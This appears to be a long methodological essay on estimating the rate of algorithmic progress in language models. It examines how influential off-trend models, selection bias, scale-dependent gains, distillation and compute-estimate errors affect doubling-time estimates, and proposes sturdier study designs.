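The main results use only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates "confident" or "likely". Scher repeated the analysis with other selections.

| Models included | Weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or likely estimates | 1.76 (57×) | 1.21 (16×) |
| The same, without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B | 1.64 (44×) | 1.21 (16×) |
| The same, released from July 2024 on | 1.85 (71×) | 1.22 (17×) |
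| Confident estimates only | 1.67 (47×) | 1.11 (13×) |
| All models with any estimate | 1.74 (55×) | 1.85 (70×) |

The last row includes Grok 4, which becomes the first model at the 50, 55, 60 and 65 thresholds. The slopes at those thresholds range from 8 to 16 powers of ten a year, and the steepest equals 2.65 × 10^16× a year. The weighted mean barely changes, because Scher gave those thresholds no weight. The median counts every threshold equally, so it rises from 16× to 70×.

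Using only the confident estimates excludes Grok 3, yet the slope at 45 is still 4.29. This doesn't settle the matter in Scher's favour, because the line is now fitted to three models released within two months. Over such a short period, an ordinary gap in compute between two developers looks like very fast progress.

All of these versions omit closed models with unknown compute. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute. With o1 in the data, Grok 3 might not have been on the line, and the slope would have been lower. Shah agrees that this is a weakness, but expects missing closed models to make the estimated rate too low in most cases. A missing efficient model makes the slope too steep if it belongs at the start of the line and too shallow if it belongs near the end.

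### Mean or median

Shah said he preferred the median because outliers affect it less, and the deletion results support that choice. Neither removing Grok 3 and Llama nor replacing the slopes at 35 and 40 with their values without R1 changes the median, although the second change more than quadruples the weighted mean when it is expressed as a yearly multiple. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also recommends using the median across lines and treating results like 30,000× a year as obvious outliers, but adds that such results reduce trust in the approach.

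Scher averages the slopes in powers of ten, and this choice of scale also affects the result. If he had averaged the yearly multiples instead, the threshold of 45 would have dominated the unweighted mean, which would have been about 2,500×.

Taking the median over thresholds protects against a bad line, but not necessarily against a bad model. A model at the start of four lines can distort all four, as Grok 4 does in the version with every estimate. If Scher had taken the median over only the nine thresholds he gives weight to, that version would have produced about 17× instead of 70×. Analysts who use this method should therefore delete each model from all its lines at once and recompute the final figure. Scher's appendix deletes models from one line at a time, and only his rerun without Grok 3 and Llama tests the headline result directly.

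A similar exercise by Ho and colleagues has the same problem. They used bands of capability 0.3 units wide instead of open-ended thresholds and required at least three record-setters in each. The rates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300×, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which mostly overlaps with it, gave 10×. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher objects that their preferred method takes its compute coefficient from only 12 models in three Llama families, which is not a much larger sample. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to doubt both estimates.

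### Catch-up efficiency and the time coefficient

Influential models explain only part of the gap between 3× and 60×. Scher set out to measure what he calls catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach a level of capability with less compute once one developer has reached it. He distinguishes this from efficiency at the frontier, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up may well be faster, because developers who follow can train on text from existing models and already know that the result is possible.

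Ho and colleagues' estimates show roughly how much the choice of models matters. With the same compute coefficient, they estimated 6× a year among models that were the most capable at release and 9× among those that made the best use of their compute. With a coefficient fitted to all models, the rates were 2.7× and 3.5×. The difference is in the expected direction but much too small to explain a rate of 60×.

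A catch-up rate also differs from the g/b of a regression because the regression uses every model's exact score and adjusts for differences in compute, whereas a record line depends only on whether a model passed the threshold. In the earlier seven-model example, the first model to qualify at a threshold of 4 is D, released in year 3 with a log10 compute of 3 and a score of 4.5. S follows a year later with a log10 compute of 2 and a score of exactly 4. The record line therefore has a slope of 1, or 10× a year, although the true rate in that dataset is 0.5, or 3.2× a year. The slope is too high because D used half a power of ten more compute than a score of 4 required, and the record line includes that excess as progress.

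This bias is probably common, because the first model past a threshold often overshoots it. GPT-4 is the clearest case. The 2025 study's narrow bands limit the problem by excluding models that score too high, but leave fewer models per line.

Record lines, like the matched comparisons in the perplexity study, do not require a compute coefficient, so they avoid the regression's collinearity, but they still depend on a few models.

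Shah also thought the method overstated catch-up for reasons unrelated to individual models. Developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also use more compute when answering, which the training compute figure doesn't include. Still, he agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up. After considering other evidence, Scher put his overall estimate at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, well below his headline estimate.

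### Two forecasts for September 2026

Both men then made a forecast starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9 on the index. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They predicted the smallest amount of training compute used for any model with a score of 65 one year later.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied yearly rate |
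|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13× |

Scher noted that the forecasts are surprisingly close, given how much the two had disagreed about the method. Shah added that he expected the measured figure to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

The deadline has passed, but neither of them appears to have published a result. Looking up which models now score 65 would not settle the question, because Artificial Analysis seems to have changed the scale. Opper's *Exaone 4.0 1.2B*, a vendor listing, gives the small EXAONE model an Intelligence Index of 2.4, but the model scored at least 25 in Scher's data. Testing it without its reasoning mode could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

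A workable substitute would be the model with the least training compute that scores at least as high as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current index. The result would again depend on one model and one compute estimate, so whoever settles the forecasts should check that estimate first and also report the qualifying model with the next-lowest compute.

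## Judging whether an off-trend model is a fair comparison

The basic regression assumes that two models with the same release date and training compute differ in score only by chance. If that is wrong for an influential off-trend model, the estimated doubling time can be off by months. Anything that makes a small recent model look too good, or a large early one look too bad, exaggerates the progress between them and shortens the estimated doubling time. The opposite errors lengthen it.

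### Developers with unusually good methods

The regression assumes that the quality of methods depends only on release date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe because it implies that Anthropic, xAI and academic groups all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Differences between developers would be harmless noise if they were unrelated to compute, but they are probably correlated with it, because developers choose their compute after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

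Whitfill derives the resulting bias for a simplified version of the 2024 perplexity equation, and the derivation carries over to the basic regression. Let q be a model's hidden advantage, meaning how many powers of ten more efficient its methods are than the average for its date. The true relationship is then:

score = a + b × (log10(compute) + q) + g × year

The analyst can't observe q and leaves it out. Let s be the slope of q on log10(compute) among models of the same date, and let G be the yearly growth of compute in powers of ten. In a large sample, the regression gives:

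estimated b = b × (1 + s)

estimated g = g − b × s × G

estimated g/b = (g/b + G) / (1 + s) − G

If bigger models also have better methods, s is positive and the regression credits compute with gains that came from methods. Because compute grows every year, this leaves less improvement for the time coefficient to explain. The estimated b is too high and the estimated g too low, and both errors lengthen the doubling time. A negative s shortens it. (Whitfill assumes that s is above −1, because otherwise more compute would appear not to help at all.)

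Even a fairly modest correlation between a model's relative compute and the quality of its methods can noticeably distort the estimated doubling time. Suppose g/b is 0.5 and G is 0.6, so the true doubling time is 7.2 months. If models with ten times the compute of their contemporaries also have methods 1.6 times better (s = 0.2), the regression gives a doubling time of 11.4 months. If their methods are 1.6 times worse, the estimate is 4.7 months.

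Whitfill also ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, assuming that developers' use of data really improved by 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. At the extremes, the error reached about a factor of four. The size of these errors depends on how much the simulated developers differ in quality, which Whitfill chose rather than measured.

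Nobody knows the sign of the correlation. Whitfill suggests that firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make it positive. But a firm with much better algorithms can release the leading model without scaling up, which would make it negative. For influential models, the analyst can ask more concrete questions, such as who built them and why they are in the dataset. Small recent models often attract attention because they perform well for their size, and few people publicize those that don't. This selection shortens the estimated doubling time. Large early models mostly came from well-funded labs whose methods were probably above average, which lengthens the estimate.

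Whitfill compares two estimates of how fast the reducible part of the loss falls as dataset size grows. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 in their 2024 study. Their calculation divides by this exponent, so Whitfill infers, as a first pass, that they may have overstated progress about ninefold, but adds that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the critique is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

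The ninefold figure is probably much too high, because selection distorts both the exponent and the yearly coefficient, and the figure corrects only the exponent. The two simulation results imply that datasets in the study grew about 2.6× a year. If selection alone had lowered the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, the true change in data efficiency under Whitfill's formula would be about −0.75 a year in natural logarithms. Developers would then have needed about twice as much text each year for the same performance, which is implausible.

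A more likely reason for much of the gap is that the preferred equation has no constant for the loss that scaling can't remove. Without that constant, data appears to affect a smaller fraction of the loss. This lowers the exponent, but it also lowers the yearly coefficient, so their ratio may stay roughly the same. The selection problem is real, but we can learn little about its size by comparing the exponents.

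### Gains that grow with compute

If better methods save more compute at some scales than at others, an off-trend model can be a misleading comparison even when its methods are typical and its recorded data are accurate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that they do when they tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues reported for 2012 to 2023.

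*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped single components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The older placement of the normalization step required 1.87× as much compute, the older optimizer 1.67×, and the older way of encoding word order 1.44×. The gains overlapped, so reverting four components together required only 1.33× as much compute, rather than the 3.55× expected if the separate effects multiplied.

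All the changes tested, including the move from LSTMs (the dominant recurrent networks before transformers), came to 7.9× at this scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) raised the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained each architecture at a range of sizes. The loss above a fixed floor scaled as compute to the power of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers. On these curves, the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute a transformer needs for the same loss grows as the transformer's compute to the power of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4.

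Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the largest budgets of 2023 in their trend, the gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balancing | 3.7× |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Kaplan and Chinchilla balancing are two rules for dividing compute between parameters and training data. The Kaplan rule of 2020 puts most of any increase in compute into parameters, and the Chinchilla rule of 2022 splits it about evenly. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain from switching from the first rule to the second, instead of measuring it. The two changes that depend on scale together account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

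If this is right, small recent models show the gain at small scale, because the regression compares them with older models of about the same size, and large early models show the gain at large scale, because it compares them with newer models of about their size. When off-trend models come in pairs like S and L in the seven-model example, with equal compute and opposite date residuals, the time coefficient is the average of the yearly gains within the pairs, weighted by partial leverage.

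Suppose better methods add 0.2 points a year at small scale and 0.8 at large scale, and the dataset has one pair of models at each scale, each pair having half of the partial leverage. The regression estimates a gain of 0.5 points a year, which is wrong at both scales. Removing the large pair changes the estimate to 0.2, so a deletion table would show that pair as extremely influential even though every record is correct.

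The right answer then depends on what the estimate is for. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the results to calculate a doubling time of about 7 months for a field that keeps scaling up, and about 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time also depends on the start date. Forethought spreads the 155-fold gain at constant compute over 2017 to 2025, whereas Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads it over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58× a year, or a doubling time of about 18 months.

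The architecture of the early models in the dataset matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so measured progress against ordinary transformers is zero. An analyst whose only large early model is an LSTM would therefore estimate a much faster rate of progress than one whose only large early model is a transformer.

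### How strong the case for scale-dependence is

Steven Byrnes gives a numerical example of this argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In the example, everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then only scales up, and the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. Byrnes argues that the method behind the eight-month estimate would then show an extra gain of about 1.4× a year.

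In a dataset that contains only transformers, the regression should find no time trend if later models are no better than earlier ones of the same size, because models since 2018 cover many dates and compute budgets. But the 2024 study starts in 2012, and about half of its models are not transformers. Those are mostly older and smaller, so a single compute coefficient has to fit two groups with different slopes, and part of the transformer's growing advantage can end up in the time coefficient. Even after 2018, date and compute are strongly correlated, which makes the estimates noisy.

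An analyst could let the compute coefficient vary with date or architecture, but that requires off-trend models at several scales. Ho and colleagues say they could not analyse scale-dependence in their 2025 benchmark study because their starting models did not span several orders of magnitude in compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the evidence against the standard model as conclusive, and sketches an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop helping once compute stops growing. Calling the evidence conclusive is too confident, because the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 FLOP and the results for 2023 extrapolate by about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues hold the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and change the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. A conference abstract of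 *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930×, twice the revised figure.

Ho broadly accepts the argument but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. He points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains that more easily. Some data improvements may even lose value with scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with old and new methods on old and new datasets. They found a combined gain of only 1.57× a year at up to 10^19 FLOP, most of it from data. They suggest that careful filtering may help small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. If so, the gain measured from a small recent model trained on heavily filtered text would be larger than the gain at the frontier.

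Other evidence suggests more scale-dependence than Gundlach and colleagues found. They count mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20, both rising with compute. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the 2022 computer vision study, a co-author notes that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down. Few developers try hard to make new methods work well with very little compute. Small recent models that use such techniques make progress look slower than it is for large models.

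There seems to be good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size. An analyst should therefore check whether the influential models are mostly small and recent or mostly large and early before applying the doubling time to another scale.

### Compute that the records omit or get wrong

In the seven-model example, a score for S that was 0.4 points too high cut the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.4. Understating S's compute by a factor of 2.5 would have the same effect, because ten times more compute adds one point in that example and 2.5 times more adds 0.4. Overstating L's compute by the same factor would also give 5.4 months. Overstating S's compute or understating L's by that factor would give 9.9 months.

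Distillation can cause much larger errors than this. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If S had a saving of that size, its score would be about 1.5 points too high for its recorded compute, and the doubling time would fall to 2.6 months. Training on synthetic data from a larger model has a similar effect.

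It isn't obvious that distilled models should be left out, though. Aaron Scher of MIRI calls excluding them unprincipled for estimates of catch-up, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. He also notes that public information often doesn't show whether a model was distilled, and that the 2025 benchmark study got similar results with distilled models included. His argument is convincing for catch-up but weaker for progress at the frontier, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability without giving the developer of the largest model a better teacher model. It makes sense to keep distilled models when estimating how soon others can match a capability, and to treat them separately when estimating the effect of better methods on the best models.

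Guesswork about training runs is another source of error. OpenAI never published how many passes over the data it used to train GPT-2. According to the database notes that Gundlach quotes, one paper reports 12 after its writers contacted the developers, and another reports 20 or 100. Training compute is proportional to that number, so the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest. If GPT-2 is an influential early model, using 100 passes when the true number was 12 would make it look very inefficient and make later progress look much too fast.

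Random errors in the compute estimates also bias the results. They make recorded compute a poorer guide to true compute, which lowers the estimated b and raises the estimated g to compensate. Whitfill's formula applies here, with s equal to minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of recorded compute around the trend. If recorded compute typically differs from the trend by a factor of five (0.7 powers of ten), and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two (0.3), then s is about −0.18, and a true doubling time of 7.2 months would be estimated as 4.8 months. Errors of a given size cause more bias in datasets with less off-trend variation.

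Most records also omit compute used after the main training run. Scher thinks this is under 10% of the total for the great majority of the models he used, but Grok 4 is a known exception. Heavy use of this later stage is recent, so omitting it tends to shorten the estimated doubling time.

### Badly balanced training and benchmark tuning

Many large early models had too little training data for their size. GPT-3, for example, had about 1.7 tokens per parameter. By the Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model with a better balance of parameters and data could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. Recent methods therefore look about three times more compute-efficient when compared with GPT-3 than they would when compared with a well-balanced model from 2020.

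This is progress in that developers in 2020 did not know the better rule, but they can only correct the mistake once. A forecaster who extends the resulting rate assumes that developers will keep finding errors this large. Gundlach makes a related point about GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest version's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, with less than a third of the tokens. GPT-2 was trained on the same text many times, and Gundlach thinks a larger dataset of similar quality would have achieved much of the saving, so the result is weaker evidence for better data than it appears.

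Small recent models often have the opposite imbalance. Developers train them on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run. This wastes training compute and makes recent methods look worse. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, for instance, was trained on about 10,000 tokens per parameter. The same formula suggests that a balanced model could have matched its loss with roughly a sixth of the compute, although the formula may not hold at such an extreme ratio. Distillation and overtraining may therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions for the same model, and correcting for only one could make the estimate worse.

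Tuning to a benchmark shortens the doubling time, because developers can only tune for tests that already exist. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the vision study's authors says that models can become better at ImageNet, the standard image classification test, without becoming better at classifying images in general, and that part of this would show up as algorithmic progress. Scher acknowledges that the Intelligence Index probably also favours recent models, because it includes tasks that hardly anyone trained models for two years earlier.

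Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raise another difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth about ten times more pretraining compute, but at a much higher cost per answer. If S were a reasoning model with that advantage and the others were not, its score would be one point higher and the doubling time would halve to 3.6 months. Some people would count this as progress in methods, but anyone who cares about the total cost of a task would want to count the extra computation.

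If most recent models share either problem, a deletion table may not reveal it, because the estimate will look stable even though it is too fast. To check, an analyst can compare the influential models on a test released after all of them, or run reasoning models with reasoning switched off.

### What to do with an influential model

Influence alone is a bad reason to exclude a model, even one at the top of the deletion table. In the seven-model example, L's record was correct, and deleting it gave the worst estimate of all. If gains depend on scale, the most influential model may also be the only evidence about progress at large scale.

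Dropping influential models also has no natural stopping point, because each time one is removed, another becomes the most influential. If an analyst keeps removing them, eventually only on-trend models will remain, and these can't provide a usable estimate. Stopping when the doubling time looks reasonable means that the analyst's expectations determine the result.

A better procedure is to go through these steps in order:

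1. Correct the record. For each influential model, check the compute estimate, the number of passes over the data, the use of distillation and the test conditions against the original documents. Check models that speed up the estimate as carefully as those that slow it down, because correcting only the surprising ones pulls the result towards what the analyst expected.

2. Model the difference, if enough models share it. A term for distilled models or reasoning models lets them have their own level, and terms for developers absorb lasting differences in the quality of their methods. For a gain that grows with compute, a constant is not enough, and the equation needs a separate compute coefficient for each architecture. If only one model has the feature, adding the term amounts to deleting that model.

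3. Exclude by a rule fixed before looking at the estimates. The rule should follow from the question and apply to every model, whether influential or not. "No models distilled from a larger one" and "no models whose compute is uncertain by more than a factor of three" are reasonable rules. "No models that score surprisingly well" is not, because selecting on scores biases the coefficients. A rule that occurs to the analyst only after seeing the deletion table can still be sensible, but its result belongs next to the original estimate and should not replace it.

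4. If none of this settles the matter, keep the model and report the doubling time with and without it, along with the reason for the doubt and the document or test that could resolve it.

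## Designs that depend less on a few models

Checking the influential models makes an estimate more trustworthy, but the estimate still depends on the same few models. Reducing that dependence requires different data or outside information about one of the coefficients. Adding more of the same data may not help. In the seven-model example, the sum of squared date residuals is 8, all of it from S and L, and adding on-trend models doesn't change it. A hundred more such models would give a very precise estimate of b + g, the total yearly gain along the trend, but they would not reduce the standard error of g. The leverage of S and L would fall only from 0.64 to 0.51 each.

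A second pair with the same dates and compute as S and L does much more. The sum doubles to 16, each off-trend model's leverage drops from 0.64 to 0.36, and the standard error of g shrinks by 29%. If someone then records one of the two small models as 4.4 instead of 4, the estimated doubling time is 6.2 months, compared with 5.4 when there was only one pair. (The correct value is 7.2.)

Because the residuals are squared, a pair three years off the trend would add 18 to the sum, more than the two existing pairs combined. But if the analyst added it to S and L alone, it would provide 69% of the information about g, and the effective number of models would be 3.5 instead of 4. Adding several moderately off-trend models from different developers is safer than adding one extreme pair.

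### Which models to add

Small models trained with current methods are easy to find, but the well-known ones are often distilled or famous for scoring well. Undistilled models that attracted little attention are more useful.

Large models with old methods are much rarer, because no company has a commercial reason to train one. Researchers would have to train them themselves and date each model by its method rather than its training run. Gundlach notes that Karpathy's 2024 replication of the largest GPT-2 cost $672. That run used about 30 billion tokens and roughly 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so a run of 10^23 FLOP at the same price per operation would cost around $250,000, before any tuning. The larger run might also fail. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han argue that much model research has consisted of removing obstacles to scaling, such as exploding gradients, and their own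 GPT-3 implementation was unstable on one dataset.

Testing existing models also costs money, so it makes sense to choose them by release date and training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used optimal experimental design to choose which models to evaluate, and recovered nearly the same curves of attainable score against compute with about 20% of the full evaluation budget. Their criterion suits a curve in compute alone. To estimate a time coefficient, the analyst would instead choose the models that give the largest sum of squared date residuals, while capping any one family's share.

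### Taking the compute coefficient from model families

Developers often release several sizes of a model together, with the same methods and similar data. Within such a family, differences in performance come mostly from compute, so date can't interfere. Ho and colleagues based the main estimate in their 2025 benchmark study on this idea. Their equation is:

capability = k × ln(compute) + quality

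Here k is the compute coefficient per unit of natural logarithm (multiplying it by 2.3 gives the gain from ten times more compute). Quality covers everything else, including algorithms and data. They fitted k in three generations of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each, and averaged the results to get 0.168. They then used this k to calculate the quality of the other models. Among non-distilled models at the frontier of capability, quality rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, halving every 4.7 months.

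Comparing models within a family largely protects the compute coefficient from Whitfill's selection problem, because members of a family share their developer's hidden advantages. However, individual families can then be influential in the regression.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly gain in quality | Efficiency rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
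| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

A low k raises the rate both directly and by increasing the estimated gain in quality, as a low b does in the basic regression. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat each k as exact, although it is estimated from a line fitted to four points. If the three slopes are a random sample of slopes across model families, a 95% interval for the average k runs from about 0.06 to 0.27.

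Ho and colleagues don't report the rate with a family left out, but their table allows a rough calculation. Without Llama 3.1, the mean k is 0.19. The yearly gain would be about 0.28, halfway between the values for the other two families, so the rate would be exp(0.28/0.19), or about 4.4×. The same interpolation gives roughly 8× without LLaMA and 10× without LLaMA 2. Depending on which family is left out, the doubling time is between about 3.6 and 5.6 months.

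They are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the others. They can't explain why its slope is so low, since as far as they know Meta did not distill the smaller models. They kept the family because they had no strong reason to exclude it. The calculation supports that choice, because removing LLaMA 2, which nobody has singled out as suspicious, moves the estimate about as far as removing Llama 3.1 does, but in the opposite direction.

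Llama 3.1's slope is also close to the k of about 0.12 implied by the study's ordinary regression on date and compute, which gave 20× a year. But Ho and colleagues warn that collinearity affects that regression, so the match is weak evidence for the low slope. Including distilled models let them add a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15. This lowered the average k only to 0.1625 and gave about 5× a year.

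Another approach compares successive models at equal training compute. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* does this for Alibaba's Qwen models from the first generation to the third. Over one seven-month gap, the models improved as much as they would have with almost four times more compute, but they improved little over two overlapping three-month gaps. The resulting best guess is 4× a year, based on very few data points.

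Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about the same compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Converting the score difference with the slope among OpenAI's non-reasoning models gives a rate of 2× to 5× a year. This pair has the same structure as S and L. Because the two models are five years apart, even a threefold error in one compute estimate would change the yearly rate by only about a quarter. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

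### Comparing models from the same developer

Mertens and colleagues account for differences between developers by giving each developer its own constant in the regression, called a fixed effect. The regression then estimates the compute coefficient by comparing a developer's larger and smaller models within a period, and the period coefficients by comparing its earlier and later models at equal compute. The constants can't remove advantages that a developer gains or loses over time.

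However, only ten major developers have their own constant. The other developers' 687 models, 85% of the data, fall into three groups by the average compute of each developer's models. Within each group, the regression still compares different developers.

Many entries are also fine-tuned copies of other models. In the leaderboard data behind the study, 211 base models account for 770 entries. A copy whose token count is unknown is given its base model's count but keeps its own upload date. A 2025 fine-tune of a 2023 model therefore looks like a recent model with little compute, even though its base uses old methods. If the fine-tuning adds little, such copies pull the time effect towards zero.

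The results vary widely between subsamples. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published coefficients, using the 19.5 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods.

| Sample | Models | Compute coefficient | Effect of last period (standard error) | Total efficiency gain | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5× | 6.7 |
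| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2× | 17 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7× | 25 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 (0.271) | 51× | 3.4 |

Gains that grow with scale could explain the contrast between the last two rows, and so could errors in the compute estimates. Mertens and colleagues took the size and training data of 16 models from LifeArchitect.AI, whose figures for large proprietary models are estimates.

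They repeated the analysis without the estimated models and found the same broad patterns, but much less growth in the compute of the top-scoring model. In the full data, it grew about 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Without those models, the last top scorer is DeepSeek-V3 and the growth is about 80-fold. Even that is probably too high, because the recorded 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 matches a calculation with all 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those would reduce the growth to about fourfold. Overstating the compute of recent models in this way also makes the estimated effect of time too small.

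The period effects also suggest an uneven pace. The middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, has an effect of 0.702, slightly more than the last period's 0.692, so all the measured shared progress came between the first period and the second. Zhang and colleagues, who used much of the same leaderboard, also found little change in the best attainable MMLU-Pro scores at fixed compute between mid-2024 and early 2025, but their test is rather coarse. They fitted a curve that 2% of models should exceed and counted it as stable if the share exceeding it in the next period was within two percentage points of that, so the share could double without counting as a change.

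Mertens and colleagues report no leverage or deletion results. They vary the score transformation, the time periods and the list of major developers, but mainly examine how these changes affect the developer effects and the shares of variation explained. A deletion test for whole groups would be easy to add. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) introduces summclust, a Stata package that calculates leverage, partial leverage and influence for whole clusters. Running it once with developers as the clusters and once with base models would show whether a few developers or base models determine the period effects.

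### Retraining old and new methods at the same compute

Researchers who train the models themselves can make date and compute unrelated. They also know how much compute each model used, give every model the same test, and don't depend on which models companies chose to release.

Patel and Han chose one published training recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of recipe and text collection at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best model size at each budget. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. At the largest budget, using newer data was equivalent to using 12 times more compute, and using newer recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times more.

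Multiplying those gains gives 44×, but the joint rate of 1.57× a year amounts to only 15× over six years. Separate gains often overlap like this, as they did in the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

In Patel and Han's experiment, the choice of recipes and datasets matters most. The joint rate compares only GPT-2's recipe on OpenWebText (2019) with OLMo-2's recipe on UltraFineWeb (2025), so nothing from the years between affects it. Patel and Han acknowledge that their multipliers are sensitive to these choices. The Pile, a later collection than OpenWebText, did worse on their test, perhaps because much of it is code, patents and scientific papers.

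Retraining also requires tuning. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates at five combinations of model size and data, and they think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars because they could not tune more. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 64 models trained from scratch at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with identical batches of data for the different architectures. It warns that differences between architectures can almost disappear in careful runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Each such run takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, 80 times Patel and Han's largest budget. Small-scale retraining could therefore miss gains that matter at larger scale, or make uneven tuning look like progress.

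Gundlach gets a similar rate from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Combining its records with the earlier history of GPT-2 gives a rate of 1.61× a year from 2019 to 2026. The contest fixes the training data, so the rate excludes gains from better data. Some winning tricks probably work only at that size, as the contest's founder has said. Both rates imply a doubling time of about 18 months, but neither is much evidence about models with a million times more compute.

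Developers can run larger comparisons. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the data recipes of two successive models by training the same 10-billion-parameter design on 300 billion tokens of each. The new recipe scored higher on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gain, 0.216, in English coding. To convert these gains into a compute saving, the developers would also have to train the old recipe with more compute and measure how much it needs to match the new one. Many published comparisons could be used to estimate an efficiency rate if each included one extra run of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 essay in which Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

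### Using outside information about the compute coefficient

Scaling experiments can also improve a regression on existing models by providing a reliable value for b. The analyst can then subtract b × log10(compute) from each score and regress the remainder on date alone, so that on-trend models help determine g. In the seven-model example, the partial leverage of S and L falls from 0.50 to 0.22 each, the same as A and E, and the effective number of models rises from 2 to 4.9. Recording S as 4.4 would give a doubling time of 6.6 months instead of 5.4.

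The risk is that the value for b is wrong. Even with all seven scores correct, a value 20% too high gives 11.1 months and one 20% too low gives 4.7 months. The experiments must also use the same performance measure and roughly the same range of compute as the regression.

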